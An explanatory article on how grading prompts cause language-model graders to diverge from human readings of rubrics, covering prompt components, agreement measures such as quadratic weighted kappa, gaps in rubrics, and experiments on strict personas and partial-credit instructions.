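# How grading prompts lead automated graders to depart from human readings of a rubric

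## How a rubric becomes a grading prompt

A rubric is a written set of criteria, usually with levels or points, that people use to mark work with no single correct form, such as essays, proofs and explanations. Schools and examination boards use rubrics so that a student's mark depends on the work and as little as possible on who reads it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, teachers, universities and software companies have also given rubrics to large language models and asked them to mark work. The text a model receives for this purpose, including the rubric, is called a grading prompt, and a language model that marks by following one is called a model grader.

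Model graders often give different marks from people who use the same rubric. Some of the difference comes from the model and would remain under any wording, but some comes from the prompt. Human markers use a good deal of knowledge that the rubric doesn't state, and the model has to guess at it unless the prompt writer spells it out.

### Rubrics and how people learn them

A criterion is one thing the grader judges when using a rubric, such as whether a proof covers every case or whether an essay supports its claims. With an analytic rubric, the grader marks each criterion separately. A grader using a holistic rubric weighs everything at once and chooses one overall mark, usually guided by a short description of the work that belongs at each level. Analytic marking gives students more to learn from, but holistic marking is quicker because it takes one decision instead of several.

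In practice, the distinction between holistic and analytic rubrics is not always clear. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, works with a school science rubric for a question about which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion with two improvements earns 3. A conclusion with one improvement earns 2, and so do two improvements with no conclusion. Any one of these elements alone earns 1. The rubric looks holistic because it yields one number, but a marker has to check for each element to reach that number, and two quite different answers can both earn a 2. *AutoSCORE* makes this check a separate step. One call to a model records whether there is a conclusion and counts the improvements, and a second call turns that record into a mark. Someone still has to decide what makes a conclusion "valid", and a rubric rarely settles every mark by itself.

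Examination boards train their examiners as well as giving them a rubric. The International Baccalaureate's *IB assessment principles and practices* (2016), a guide for the people who mark its school examinations, describes how this works. A principal examiner decides what the right answer is and how to award marks, and every other examiner must follow that standard. Once candidates' answers have come in, the principal examiner and senior colleagues meet to agree on marks for a set of scripts. Ordinary examiners first practise on some of these, with access to the agreed marks and the principal examiner's comments. They then mark a qualification set without help, and may start live marking only if their marks fall within a fixed tolerance. During live marking, the board gives them more of the agreed scripts, which it calls seeds, and suspends examiners whose marks repeatedly miss the agreed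 ones. The senior examiners also add to the marking notes, for example with acceptable answers that candidates actually wrote.

*Thinking about making the right mark*, an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, describes a similar meeting where examiners mark under close supervision and discuss candidates' answers. They later get written feedback on a sample of their scripts. The International Baccalaureate moderates coursework that teachers mark for their own students. An outside examiner reviews a sample, and the board adjusts the whole school's marks if the teacher's standard is out of line. University courses use a looser process. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) points out that graders there try the rubric on a few answers, revise it when something unexpected turns up, and compare borderline cases.

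As they learn to mark, graders pick up conventions, which are shared rules that the rubric does not state. For example, graders on a course may all know that nobody loses a mark for skipping routine algebra. A grading prompt usually replaces all of this learning with text. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model read each assignment once, with no marked examples and no memory of the other assignments. They chose this setup because it matches how university staff most commonly use these models now.

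### The parts of a grading prompt

Grading prompts have no standard form, but the same parts recur. The short prompt below, invented for a four-mark school science question, contains all of them.

```
TASK: Mark one student's answer to the question below, out of 4.

QUESTION: A puddle dries up on a warm, windy day, although the
water never boils. Explain why.

RUBRIC: Each idea is worth one mark.
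 (a) Water molecules move at different speeds.
 (b) The fastest ones at the surface escape into the air.
 (c) Warmth makes more of them fast enough to escape.
 (d) Wind carries the vapour off, so fewer molecules return.

REFERENCE SOLUTION: Some water molecules move faster than others, and the fastest ones at the surface escape as vapour. On a warm day more of them are fast enough. The wind removes the vapour before it can turn back into water.

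GUIDELINES: Accept everyday words. Ignore spelling. Give no mark for
an idea that is not in the answer.

MARKED EXAMPLE: "The sun heats it so it evaporates quicker and the
wind blows it away." 2 marks, for (c) and (d).

PERSONA: You are an experienced science teacher, strict but fair.

OUTPUT: For each of (a) to (d) give 0 or 1 and quote the words that
earned the mark. Then give the total.

STUDENT'S ANSWER: ...
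```

The task and the question establish what the work is for and who wrote it. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses a fuller version, which states that the student is writing 700 to 1,000 characters for university managers after a simulated security incident. This gives the model some basis for judging the tone. The puddle prompt gives no such context, not even the students' age, so it is unclear whether the model should expect the physics of a twelve-year-old or of a first-year undergraduate.

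The rubric sets what earns credit and how much. Here the teacher has decided that knowing about the wind is worth as much as knowing why water evaporates at all, and that a student can earn (d) without (a). Both choices are debatable, but they are easy to miss because a list of one-mark points looks neutral.

A reference solution is a correct answer for the grader to compare with the student's. It matters most in mathematics, where models make calculation errors. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, a study of state school tests in Massachusetts, treat the answer key as a source of verified results, so that the model need not work them out. Whether students must follow the reference solution's method or may use another is a pedagogical decision. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics for judging AI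 answers, has a template that describes an expert's method as one example of a good method and allows for others. The puddle prompt has no sentence allowing for other explanations, so a student who correctly explains evaporation in terms of energy instead of speed could lose marks.

Guidelines are rules for applying the rubric, and marking conventions naturally belong there. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the instructor supplies a scanned reference solution and a short list of numbered rules. The software copies the rules word for word into the prompt, and the model has to cite them by number when it explains a mark. Only the solution and the rules change from course to course, so the list has to include any local convention that the solution does not make obvious. Guidelines also set how freely to give partial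 credit, which is some of the available points for partly correct work. Sapkota and Murshed's template offers two policies. The stricter one requires explicit evidence and complete justification. The more liberal one allows credit for a valid idea in poor notation, as long as the model does not infer reasoning that is absent.

Marked examples are the part of a grading prompt most like an examiner's practice scripts. Tian and colleagues gave their models real student answers at different score points. An example can settle a case that would be hard to cover with a rule. In the puddle prompt, "the wind blows it away" could mean that the wind pushes the liquid along the ground, but the teacher took "it" to mean the vapour and gave the mark. That is a judgement about student intent, meaning what a grader infers the student meant by an incomplete or unclear answer. The example is also in tension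 with the guideline just above it, because the student never mentions molecules, let alone molecules returning. A human trainee would ask about this, but a model has to work out from one example how far to relax the guideline.

The persona is a sentence or two describing who the grader is supposed to be. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant" as the neutral setting on two university computing exams, and wrote harsher and more lenient alternatives. A persona is meant to set severity, a grader's general tendency to give lower marks than others for the same work. Wording alone sets severity poorly, because examiners learn how strict to be by comparing their marks with the agreed ones, and a model that is only told to be "strict" gets no such correction.

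The output format, set in the final lines of the prompt, can decide whether the model marks analytically or holistically, even when the rubric's wording stays the same. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* has the model return 0 or 1 for every criterion, which rules out half marks. Corsi and colleagues tried three procedures: the model gave a mark directly, worked criterion by criterion, or first chose a degree class and then a mark within it.

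Real prompts are much longer than the puddle prompt. On one exam, the prompts used by Habibullah and colleagues reach about 22,000 characters, and half to two thirds of that is reference material that is the same for every student. Different people may well write different parts of a prompt at different times, so the parts can easily contradict each other.

AI developers build prompts in much the same way to score the output of other AI systems, both for benchmarks (standard tests that compare models) and for training, where developers use the scores to teach a system which of its answers to prefer. *Rubricon* serves both uses. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a model writes a rubric whose items carry labels such as "essential", "optional" or "pitfall", and a model judge then gives each answer one holistic rating. Some of the evidence about grading prompts comes from this work,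 because changing the prompt while holding the answers fixed isolates the effect of wording, whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote the answers.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a teacher and two model graders mark five answers to the puddle question. The marks are invented.

| Student | Teacher | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 2 |
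| Ella | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The simplest summary is exact agreement, the share of answers on which the two marks coincide. It is one in five for both models. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, ignoring direction. With $h_n$ for the human mark on answer $n$, $m_n$ for the model's mark and $N$ for the number of answers, it is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} |m_n - h_n|.$$

Each model is off by one mark on four answers and right on the fifth, so both have a mean absolute error of 0.8. These two measures don't distinguish between the models.

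The two models grade students very differently. The signed error, which is the average of $m_n - h_n$ with its sign kept, is −0.8 for Model A and +0.8 for Model B. If 2 is the pass mark, the teacher passes three students, Model A passes two and Model B passes everyone. The models also need different remedies, because a guideline that loosened partial credit might help Model A but would make Model B worse. Habibullah and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real exam marked out of 35, using one of Google's cheaper models, Gemini Flash-Lite, with a lenient and a strict persona. The mean absolute errors were comparable, but the signed errors were +4.01 for the lenient persona and −5.44 for the strict one.

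Research on automated marking relies most on a fourth measure, quadratic weighted kappa. It is a chance-corrected measure of agreement on ordered marks, and it penalises large gaps more than small ones. In a form equivalent to the one in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{T_O}{T_E}, \qquad T_O = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\,w_{ij}, \qquad T_E = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}\,w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2.$$

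$T_O$ is the total penalty for the gaps between the two graders' marks, and $T_E$ is the total expected by chance. Here $i$ is a mark the human might give, $j$ is a mark the model might give, and $k$ is the number of possible marks, which is five for a question marked from 0 to 4. $O_{ij}$ is the observed number of answers that got $i$ from the human and $j$ from the model. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each grader's overall distribution of marks stayed the same but the two sets of marks were uncorrelated (*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, 2015). It equals the number of times the human gave $i$ multiplied by the number of times the model gave $j$, divided by the number of answers. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, which is 0 when the marks agree, 1/16 for a gap of one mark, 4/16 for a gap of two, and 1 when one grader gives 0 and the other gives 4.

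Model A's four one-mark gaps make the top of the fraction 4/16, or 0.25. The bottom comes from pairing each of the teacher's five marks with each of the model's five, regardless of whose answer each mark was for. The average penalty over those 25 pairs is 0.125, so the total for five answers is 5 × 0.125 = 0.625. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.625 = 0.6. Model B's marks mirror Model A's around the middle of the scale, and its kappa is also 0.6.

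A value of 1 means perfect agreement, a value near 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement (*Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment*, 2026). Tian and colleagues give 0.70 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.80 as the usual target for operational use. Both invented models fall short by the same amount, but for opposite reasons.

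Kappa is still useful. A program that gives every answer a 2 without reading it would again have a mean absolute error of 0.8 on these five students. Its signed error would be exactly zero, because its scores are too high for Dev and Ella and too low for Ana and Ben, and the differences cancel. Judged by signed error alone, it would be the best of the three, but its kappa is 0, which means no agreement beyond chance.

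Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, is nevertheless sceptical of kappa for examination work. An exam board does not much care that its markers beat chance. It wants to know how far they fall short of perfection. Kappa also depends on how the marks are spread: in a class where nearly everyone deserves a 2 or a 3, the expected disagreement is small, and the same few errors pull the value down much further. Correlation has a different blind spot. A marker who is always exactly one mark too generous correlates perfectly with the correct marks. (Models A and B both correlate with the teacher at about 0.90.)

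Bramley argues that markers can differ in several ways at once. They may disagree about what makes one answer better than another, be more or less severe, use the scale differently (for instance, by bunching marks in the middle), or be erratic. No single number separates all of these, so Corsi and colleagues report rank correlation, kappa, absolute error and signed error together. Bramley would also show the whole distribution of differences where there is room, which seems right, especially for small classes.

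### The human baseline

All these measures use the human mark as the standard, but a second competent teacher would probably not have given Chloe and the others exactly the same marks, so some of the gap between a model and one teacher comes from the teacher's own variability. A model's agreement with a teacher should therefore be compared with the human baseline, which is how closely human graders agree with one another on the same work. According to Tian and colleagues, the founding standard in automated scoring is that human–machine agreement should match or exceed human–human agreement.

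The meaning of a model's agreement rate with human graders can depend on how often those graders agree with each other. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants to grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. One graduate assistant, one undergraduate assistant and a model independently graded each student's work. On the quality of the solutions, the model chose the same rubric item as the graduate assistants 67% of the time, while the graduates and undergraduates agreed with each other 87% of the time. The difficulty of marking proofs therefore does not explain most of the model's disagreement.

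A baseline borrowed from other studies is much weaker. Corsi and colleagues had only one final mark per assignment, so they used older studies of British university marking, where correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Their best model at Cambridge reached a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, which is within that range. But the range is so wide that it excludes very little, and it comes from other students' work, marked in the 1990s or before.

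Habibullah and colleagues had better data, since two people had independently marked each of the 570 scripts in one of their exams. The two totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, ranging from 0.85 for the closest pair of graders to 3.55 for the furthest apart. Comparing the model's error with this gap slightly favours the model, because the researchers measured its error against the average of the two graders, and averaging cancels some of each person's noise. If all three made independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the model's mean absolute error would be about 13% smaller than the average gap between the humans, even though it was no better at marking than either of them.

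To get round this they added a test that treats the model as a third grader. For each student they computed

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|M-G_1| + |M-G_2|\bigr) - |G_1-G_2|,$$

where $M$ is the model's mark and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two human marks. They then averaged $d$ over students. A result below zero means that the model differs from the humans by less than they differ from each other. If the graders give 20 and 24 and the model gives 22, $d$ is 2 − 4, or −2.

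Habibullah and colleagues call such a model more reliable, not more correct, because the graders' marks are the only thing to check it against. This distinction matters most when the graders agree. If both graders accept a skipped step because graders in the course always have, but the model deducts a mark because the rubric requires every step, the calculation counts the deduction as the model's error.

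## What a written rubric leaves undecided

A teacher can copy a whole rubric into a grading prompt and still leave room for different marks for the same answer. Graders who forgive a skipped step because their course always has are using a rule that isn't in the rubric. Rubrics can be incomplete in other ways too, as an invented physics question with a short rubric shows.

> A 0.5 kg ball drops 20 metres from a roof. (a) How fast is it moving when it lands? (b) What is its kinetic energy at that moment? Explain your reasoning. (10 marks)
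>
> *Rubric:* Give credit for sound reasoning and for correct results. Deduct more for major errors than for minor ones.

The answers are 20 m/s and 100 joules, taking gravity as 10 m/s². The rubric has at least five gaps, although it looks reasonable.

A written rubric doesn't settle trade-offs between its criteria. Suppose a teacher's two criteria are a good explanation of the physics and correct numbers. One student explains the physics well but gets both numbers wrong, while another writes only the correct numbers, "20 m/s, 100 J". Each has met one criterion, and the teacher hasn't written down which matters more.

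"Major error" is vague. A third student correctly finds that the square of the speed is 400, forgets to take the square root, and answers 400 m/s. The error is perhaps minor, because only one line of arithmetic is missing. But 400 m/s is faster than sound, which is implausible for a ball dropped off a roof, and a teacher who wants students to check their answers could fairly call the error major. Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that the boundary between minor and major errors explains some of the harsh marks in their study of proofs, where the model often found real mistakes but put the work in a lower category than the teaching assistants did.

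The course will also have unstated marking conventions. Everyone in the class may know that gravity is taken as 10 rather than 9.81, and that units can be left until the last line. Writing a convention down usually helps, but some disagreements come from a model misapplying a rule it has been given. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), one question asked students to compute two vectors, the error and the residual, without fixing which quantity to subtract from which, so the rubric accepted either sign. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still made more mistakes on this question in applying the rubric than in reading the handwriting, which no model did on any other question.

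In part (b), the student who found 400 m/s uses the right formula with her wrong speed and gets 40,000 joules. Many teachers would give full credit for (b), because she already lost marks for the mistake in (a). A grader who only compares her result with the reference solution will take marks off twice. Telling the model not to penalize the same mistake again may not be enough, because a prompt that includes only part (b) leaves out the answer to (a) that the model needs to apply this rule.

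Finally, a rubric leaves open how much understanding to infer from a student's words. A student who writes "the height turns into speed" may be giving a compressed but correct account of energy conservation, or may be half remembering a phrase from a lesson. The rubric gives credit for sound reasoning, but the marker has only the sentence to go on. A teacher who recognises the phrase as her own still has to decide whether the student understood it or is just repeating it.

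A teacher could close some of these gaps with a few extra sentences that set weights, list conventions and say how to grade an error that carries over. Vague terms and inferences about understanding are much harder to specify.

### When the weights settle the result

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for the first gap, comparing two answers at a time. A weighting gives each criterion a share of the total, with the shares adding up to 1, and is admissible if the rubric allows it. A rubric with no guidance on priorities allows many weightings, and each priority the teacher adds rules some out.

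Let $x_k$ be the amount by which answer A beats answer B on criterion $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. A's overall lead, which Pan and colleagues call the utility difference, is $\sum_k w_k x_k$. Different weightings give different leads, so they compute the smallest and largest over the whole admissible set $W$:

$$\Bigl[\ \min_{w\in W}\textstyle\sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k\ \Bigr].$$

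The rubric supports A if the whole interval is above zero and B if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise it supports neither, because neither verdict holds under every permitted weighting.

In the physics example, let answer A have sound reasoning and a wrong result, and let answer B have the right result and no reasoning. A is ahead by 1 on reasoning and behind by 1 on the result. If reasoning has weight $w$, the result has weight $1-w$, and A's lead is

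$$w - (1-w) = 2w - 1.$$

Suppose the department lets reasoning count for anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A's lead then ranges from −0.4 to +0.4, so two teachers could both follow the rubric and pick opposite winners. If the department adds that reasoning must count for at least 0.6, the lead ranges from +0.2 to +0.4, and A wins under every permitted weighting.

The exact marks are still not fully settled. Answer A could get 6 or 7 out of 10, depending on the weighting, so ranking two answers takes less guidance than marking them. Adding guidance can settle an open comparison but can't reverse a settled one, because a verdict that holds for every allowed weighting still holds when fewer weightings are allowed.

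This account fits holistic rubrics best, because an analytic rubric that gives each criterion a fixed number of points already sets the weights. The account also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. A cap such as "no more than 4 marks without working" breaks that assumption, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and strict priorities need separate treatment.

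### What models do with an open comparison

A grader can name a winner even when the rubric favors neither answer. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the grader doesn't state the extra premise behind its choice. To measure it, they built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks such as deciding whether 66 or 11 is larger. Each task comes with pairs of answers and five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In one pair, both answers are correct, but only A includes the required supporting facts and only B keeps to the word limit.

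For the main test, the researchers gave the models a list showing which answer, if either, each criterion favoured. They left out the answers themselves so that the models couldn't misread them. The prompt also contained a complete rule. A winner had to be ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and where criteria conflicted, the correct reply was "underdetermined". The prompt explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

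Six open-weight models took this test without step-by-step reasoning and made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named an unsupported winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Swapping the labels A and B changed many of these choices. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same option both times, it always chose the one ahead on more criteria, which is the majority vote the prompt had forbidden.

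Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models that worked through the comparison before replying broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. A reasoning model given the criterion scores and a full rule for combining them will probably apply the rule correctly.

Teachers rarely supply either, so a further test used conditions closer to ordinary marking. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers in 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. Under the explicit rule, it named no winners in 400 presentations. Under a prompt that left trade-offs open and allowed "underdetermined" as a reply, it named a winner in 176. In 119 of these (29.8% of the 400), it gave no premise to justify the choice. Some of those 119 outputs described each criterion and then announced a winner, and 52 contained no explanation.

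GPT-6.1-sol seems to have counted the criteria on which each answer led. Whenever it picked a winner and one answer led on more criteria, it picked that answer. It picked a winner in 96% of cases where the count was four to one, but in only 5% where it was one to one. A teacher who lists five criteria without weights may therefore get roughly equal weighting, with neatness counting as much as correctness. The tasks were artificial, and the two prompts differed in output format as well as in the rule, so the exact rates may not carry over to essays or proofs.

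Equal weighting isn't wrong in itself, because a marker has to give a mark even when the rubric doesn't settle the weights. But unless the model's output includes this assumption, the teacher can't tell whether a surprising mark came from the student's work or from a weighting that nobody chose.

### The same rule with different scores

Weights are only useful once someone has scored each criterion, and people score the same criterion differently. Pan and colleagues measured this effect without a model, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. When the researchers applied their strict rule to one rater's criterion scores, it wrongly predicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%).

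They then replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, without changing the rule or the overall preference. Errors rose to 780, or 28.8%. Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar error rate, so averaging didn't cause the increase.

Each rater's overall preference fitted that rater's own reading of the criteria, but raters often read the criteria differently. If one rater finds A's reasoning clearer and another finds B's clearer, the same rule for combining criteria gives them different winners, even when both apply it perfectly. To reproduce a rater's decisions, a model therefore has to score the criteria as that rater does, as well as combine them the same way.

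Models have the same difficulty. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed on exactly how the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, following the strict rule, still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of those pairs. In all 16, its scores on the criteria did not conflict.

If a teacher can't put numbers on priorities, inferring them from past decisions can settle more comparisons, but the comparisons that a rubric leaves open are also the ones where an added premise is most likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to infer weightings for 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier choices from each. For two raters, no weighting fitted all of the choices. The inferred weightings settled 110 more comparisons than the strict rule had, but they contradicted the rater in 16 (15%) of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference. The rate was 0.7% for the comparisons that the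 strict rule could settle alone. The gap was smaller in a second dataset, with 30,425 comparisons on four criteria. Limiting each weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 settled slightly more cases, and the disagreement was 3.9% on the new ones and 0.9% on the rest.

### Standards that markers don't write down

The 0.6% figure may make the raters look more systematic than they were. Someone who has already decided that A is better can score the criteria to match, and some evidence suggests that university markers work this way. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two British universities to think aloud as they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria, and those who did mostly turned to them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a mark. A rubric describes, at best, only part of how such markers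 grade.

Education researchers have long argued that adding detail to a rubric can't make it complete. Industrial standards can be complete because they use measurements that need no interpretation. To test eye protectors under the Australian and New Zealand standard, for example, a laboratory fires a 6 mm steel ball at the lens at 45 metres per second, and the lens fails if the ball goes through. A phrase like "moderate insight" has no equivalent test, and defining it as "some original analysis" still leaves markers to decide how much is "some". Markers adjust the meaning of such words to fit the work in front of them, which is why the same descriptors can serve for first-year students and finalists. *Conceptual Acrobatics*, a study based on interviews around the UK, makes the general criticism that nobody can write standards down completely because they are partly tacit and depend on context.

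In *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016) looked for the criteria that assessors use in practice. They used the repertory grid method, in which people compare examples and say in their own words what distinguishes them, so the answers needn't match the official criteria. As the title suggests, they doubt that written criteria can make marking consistent.

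Graders think of some criteria only after they start marking. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, who saw this in people grading language model outputs and called it criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to change those criteria, and some criteria made sense only in relation to particular outputs. The physics teacher may not think of penalising impossible speeds until she marks a script in which a ball travels at 400 m/s. She can then go back over the scripts she has already marked, but a model using last week's prompt won't have the new rule.

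All this is a strong argument against relying on a rubric's wording alone, but a weaker one against grading prompts, because a prompt can also contain marked work with reasons for each mark, much like an examiner's practice scripts. Experiments have to settle whether a model can learn enough from a handful of examples.

### Settling on one reading

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn that a model given a term with several legitimate meanings chooses one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally argue over the meaning. They call this ambiguity collapse.

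A term in a rubric can be ambiguous or vague. "Reasoning" in the physics rubric is ambiguous because it could mean the equations or an explanation in words. "Major" is vague because its meaning is clear enough, but not how serious an error must be to count. The teacher can fix the ambiguity with a definition. Defining "major error" would help with many scripts, but some would still be borderline, and the model would have to classify their errors as major or not.

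Human markers also fill gaps in a rubric with their own readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model can apply one reading at enormous scale, and that users tend to accept its confident answers where they might have argued with a colleague. They add that institutions usually fix meanings through a recognisable procedure, with stated reasons and named people, so that others can appeal. This last point applies much better to an examination board than to a teacher marking alone, whose private reading of "major" is as hard to challenge as a model's.

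When several models agree, their agreement could create the illusion that the rubric allows only one reading. Someone who runs three models on the same scripts might therefore mistake a unanimous result for proof that the rubric is clear.

The argument is conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't measure how often collapse happens in marking. The TradeoffBench results partly support the argument, since GPT-6.1-sol often chose a winner without giving a reason. But the model also answered "underdetermined" in 220 of the 400 open presentations, so collapse isn't inevitable. A grading prompt that accepts only a number removes that option, but the prompt writer can restore it by letting the model flag a script for a person to read.

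Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe another approach, from content moderation, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to a human, and the policy may need rewriting. A teacher could do the same with a rubric. If replacing "major error" with "serious error" changes a student's mark, that script is probably near a boundary.

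### Whether there is one human reading to capture

Human graders also read rubrics differently from one another, so there may be no single human reading for a prompt to capture.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, develop this objection for models that judge AI output. They argue that many items have more than one correct rating, and that the usual format hides this by making raters choose only one. Suppose a teacher and a model would both accept either 6 or 7 for an answer. If the teacher tends to enter the lower mark in such cases and the model the higher, their marks will differ even though they judge the work the same way. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models on rating text for toxicity, the standard way of checking models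 against human ratings selected one that performed about a third worse than the model their method selected.

The objection is strongest for essays and similar work, where experienced markers notice different things. It is weaker where a course has trained its graders. The teaching assistants in the study by Mahinpei and colleagues usually agreed on the quality of a proof, which would be hard to explain if each read the rubric differently. An automated grader can therefore try to match their shared reading, even though that reading doesn't settle how to grade every script.

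An authority can also decide which mark graders should match, as examination boards do when a principal examiner agrees the marks for seed scripts. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, from Cambridge Assessment, calls these "definitive marks". Other marks may also be reasonable, but because the board has chosen this one, a grading prompt can be checked on whether it reproduces it.

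Where nobody has that authority, researchers can compare the model's mark with the range of human marks. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports how often a model's total for an essay, out of 27, falls between the lowest and highest totals from human markers. If two people give an essay 14 and 18, a model that gives 15 is within the range, although it agrees with neither. This is fairer than holding the model to one teacher's mark, but the range widens as the human markers get less consistent, and one careless marker can make almost any mark acceptable.

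## Experiments on strictness and partial credit instructions

Two markers can agree about what a student got wrong and still disagree about how many marks to deduct. Rubrics often don't specify this, so prompt writers add a sentence about severity, such as "be strict" or "be generous with partial credit". Researchers can test its effect by having a model grade the same scripts twice with the same rubric, changing only that sentence. Apart from some random variation between runs, any change in the marks comes from the instruction.

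### A strict preamble on a computer vision exam

Habibullah and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 171 configurations, each combining a model with a version of the prompt. They used their exam with 570 double-marked scripts, a computer vision exam in which students wrote code to classify and segment images. Three questions counted towards a total of 35 points. The default prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, guidelines, a breakdown of the marks for each small task, and the neutral persona ("strict but fair").

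The two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average on this exam, which serves as the human baseline. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the neutral persona, had a mean absolute error of 1.64 and a signed error of +0.01. It also passed the fairer third-grader test, differing from the two humans by 0.54 points less than they differed from each other. The rubric and the rest of the prompt were therefore good enough for a capable model to mark this exam at least as reliably as a teaching assistant. The 17 open-weight models did worse, with errors from 2.85 to 7.49.

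The researchers then replaced the neutral persona with a strict one that began, "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." It told the model to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or out of line with the rubric, and ended, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." An instructor worried about grade inflation could easily write something similar.

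Habibullah and colleagues counted a model's marking as usable if its error stayed below 8 points, about three times the gap between the human graders. Under the strict persona, 14 of the 17 open-weight models went over this limit. The table gives mean absolute errors for some of the models. The first three are closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest are open-weight.

| Model | Neutral persona | Strict persona |
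|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.52 | 13.52 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5.66 | 21.02 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 |

Mistral's error of 26.03 nearly equals the average human mark because the model gave almost every student zero. Llama-3.1-8B gave all 570 students zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56. There was no sign of this in the neutral results, where Mistral was the fifth most accurate of the 17 open-weight models.

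Larger models were not reliably more robust. The correlation between model size and damage was only −0.21, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, did worse than most of the smaller models. The two largest models stayed under the limit, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and family. Most of the 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more robust. Step-by-step reasoning may also help. Under the strict persona, it reduced the error of Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap closed model, from 5.75 to 3.73.

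No closed model exceeded the limit on this exam, though some were barely usable. GPT-5.5's error started slightly below the human baseline and ended well above it. Its signed error went from −1.65 to −4.25, so the strict persona lowered the average student's total by another 2.6 marks out of 35. Flash-Lite's rank correlation with the human totals barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.83. It ranked the students in nearly the same order as before but gave them lower marks, which matters a great deal to anyone near the pass mark.

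### The two sentences that did the damage

The strict persona differs from the neutral one in both its tone and its rule about withholding credit. To separate the effects of the two, Habibullah and colleagues also tested "rigorous" and "exacting" personas, which sounded stern but had no such rule. Each pushed only two of 13 open-weight models over the limit.

They then kept the two policy sentences and replaced the word "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR". Across five models, changing the adjective moved the error by about one to two points, in no consistent direction. Mistral still had an error of 25.05 when prompted as a "FAIR" teaching assistant with the harsh policy.

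To separate the effects of the two policy sentences, the researchers ran a 2×2 test on three models. They kept the "HARSH" opening and added neither sentence, one of them, or both.

| Model | Opening only | With minimum score | With no partial credit | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |

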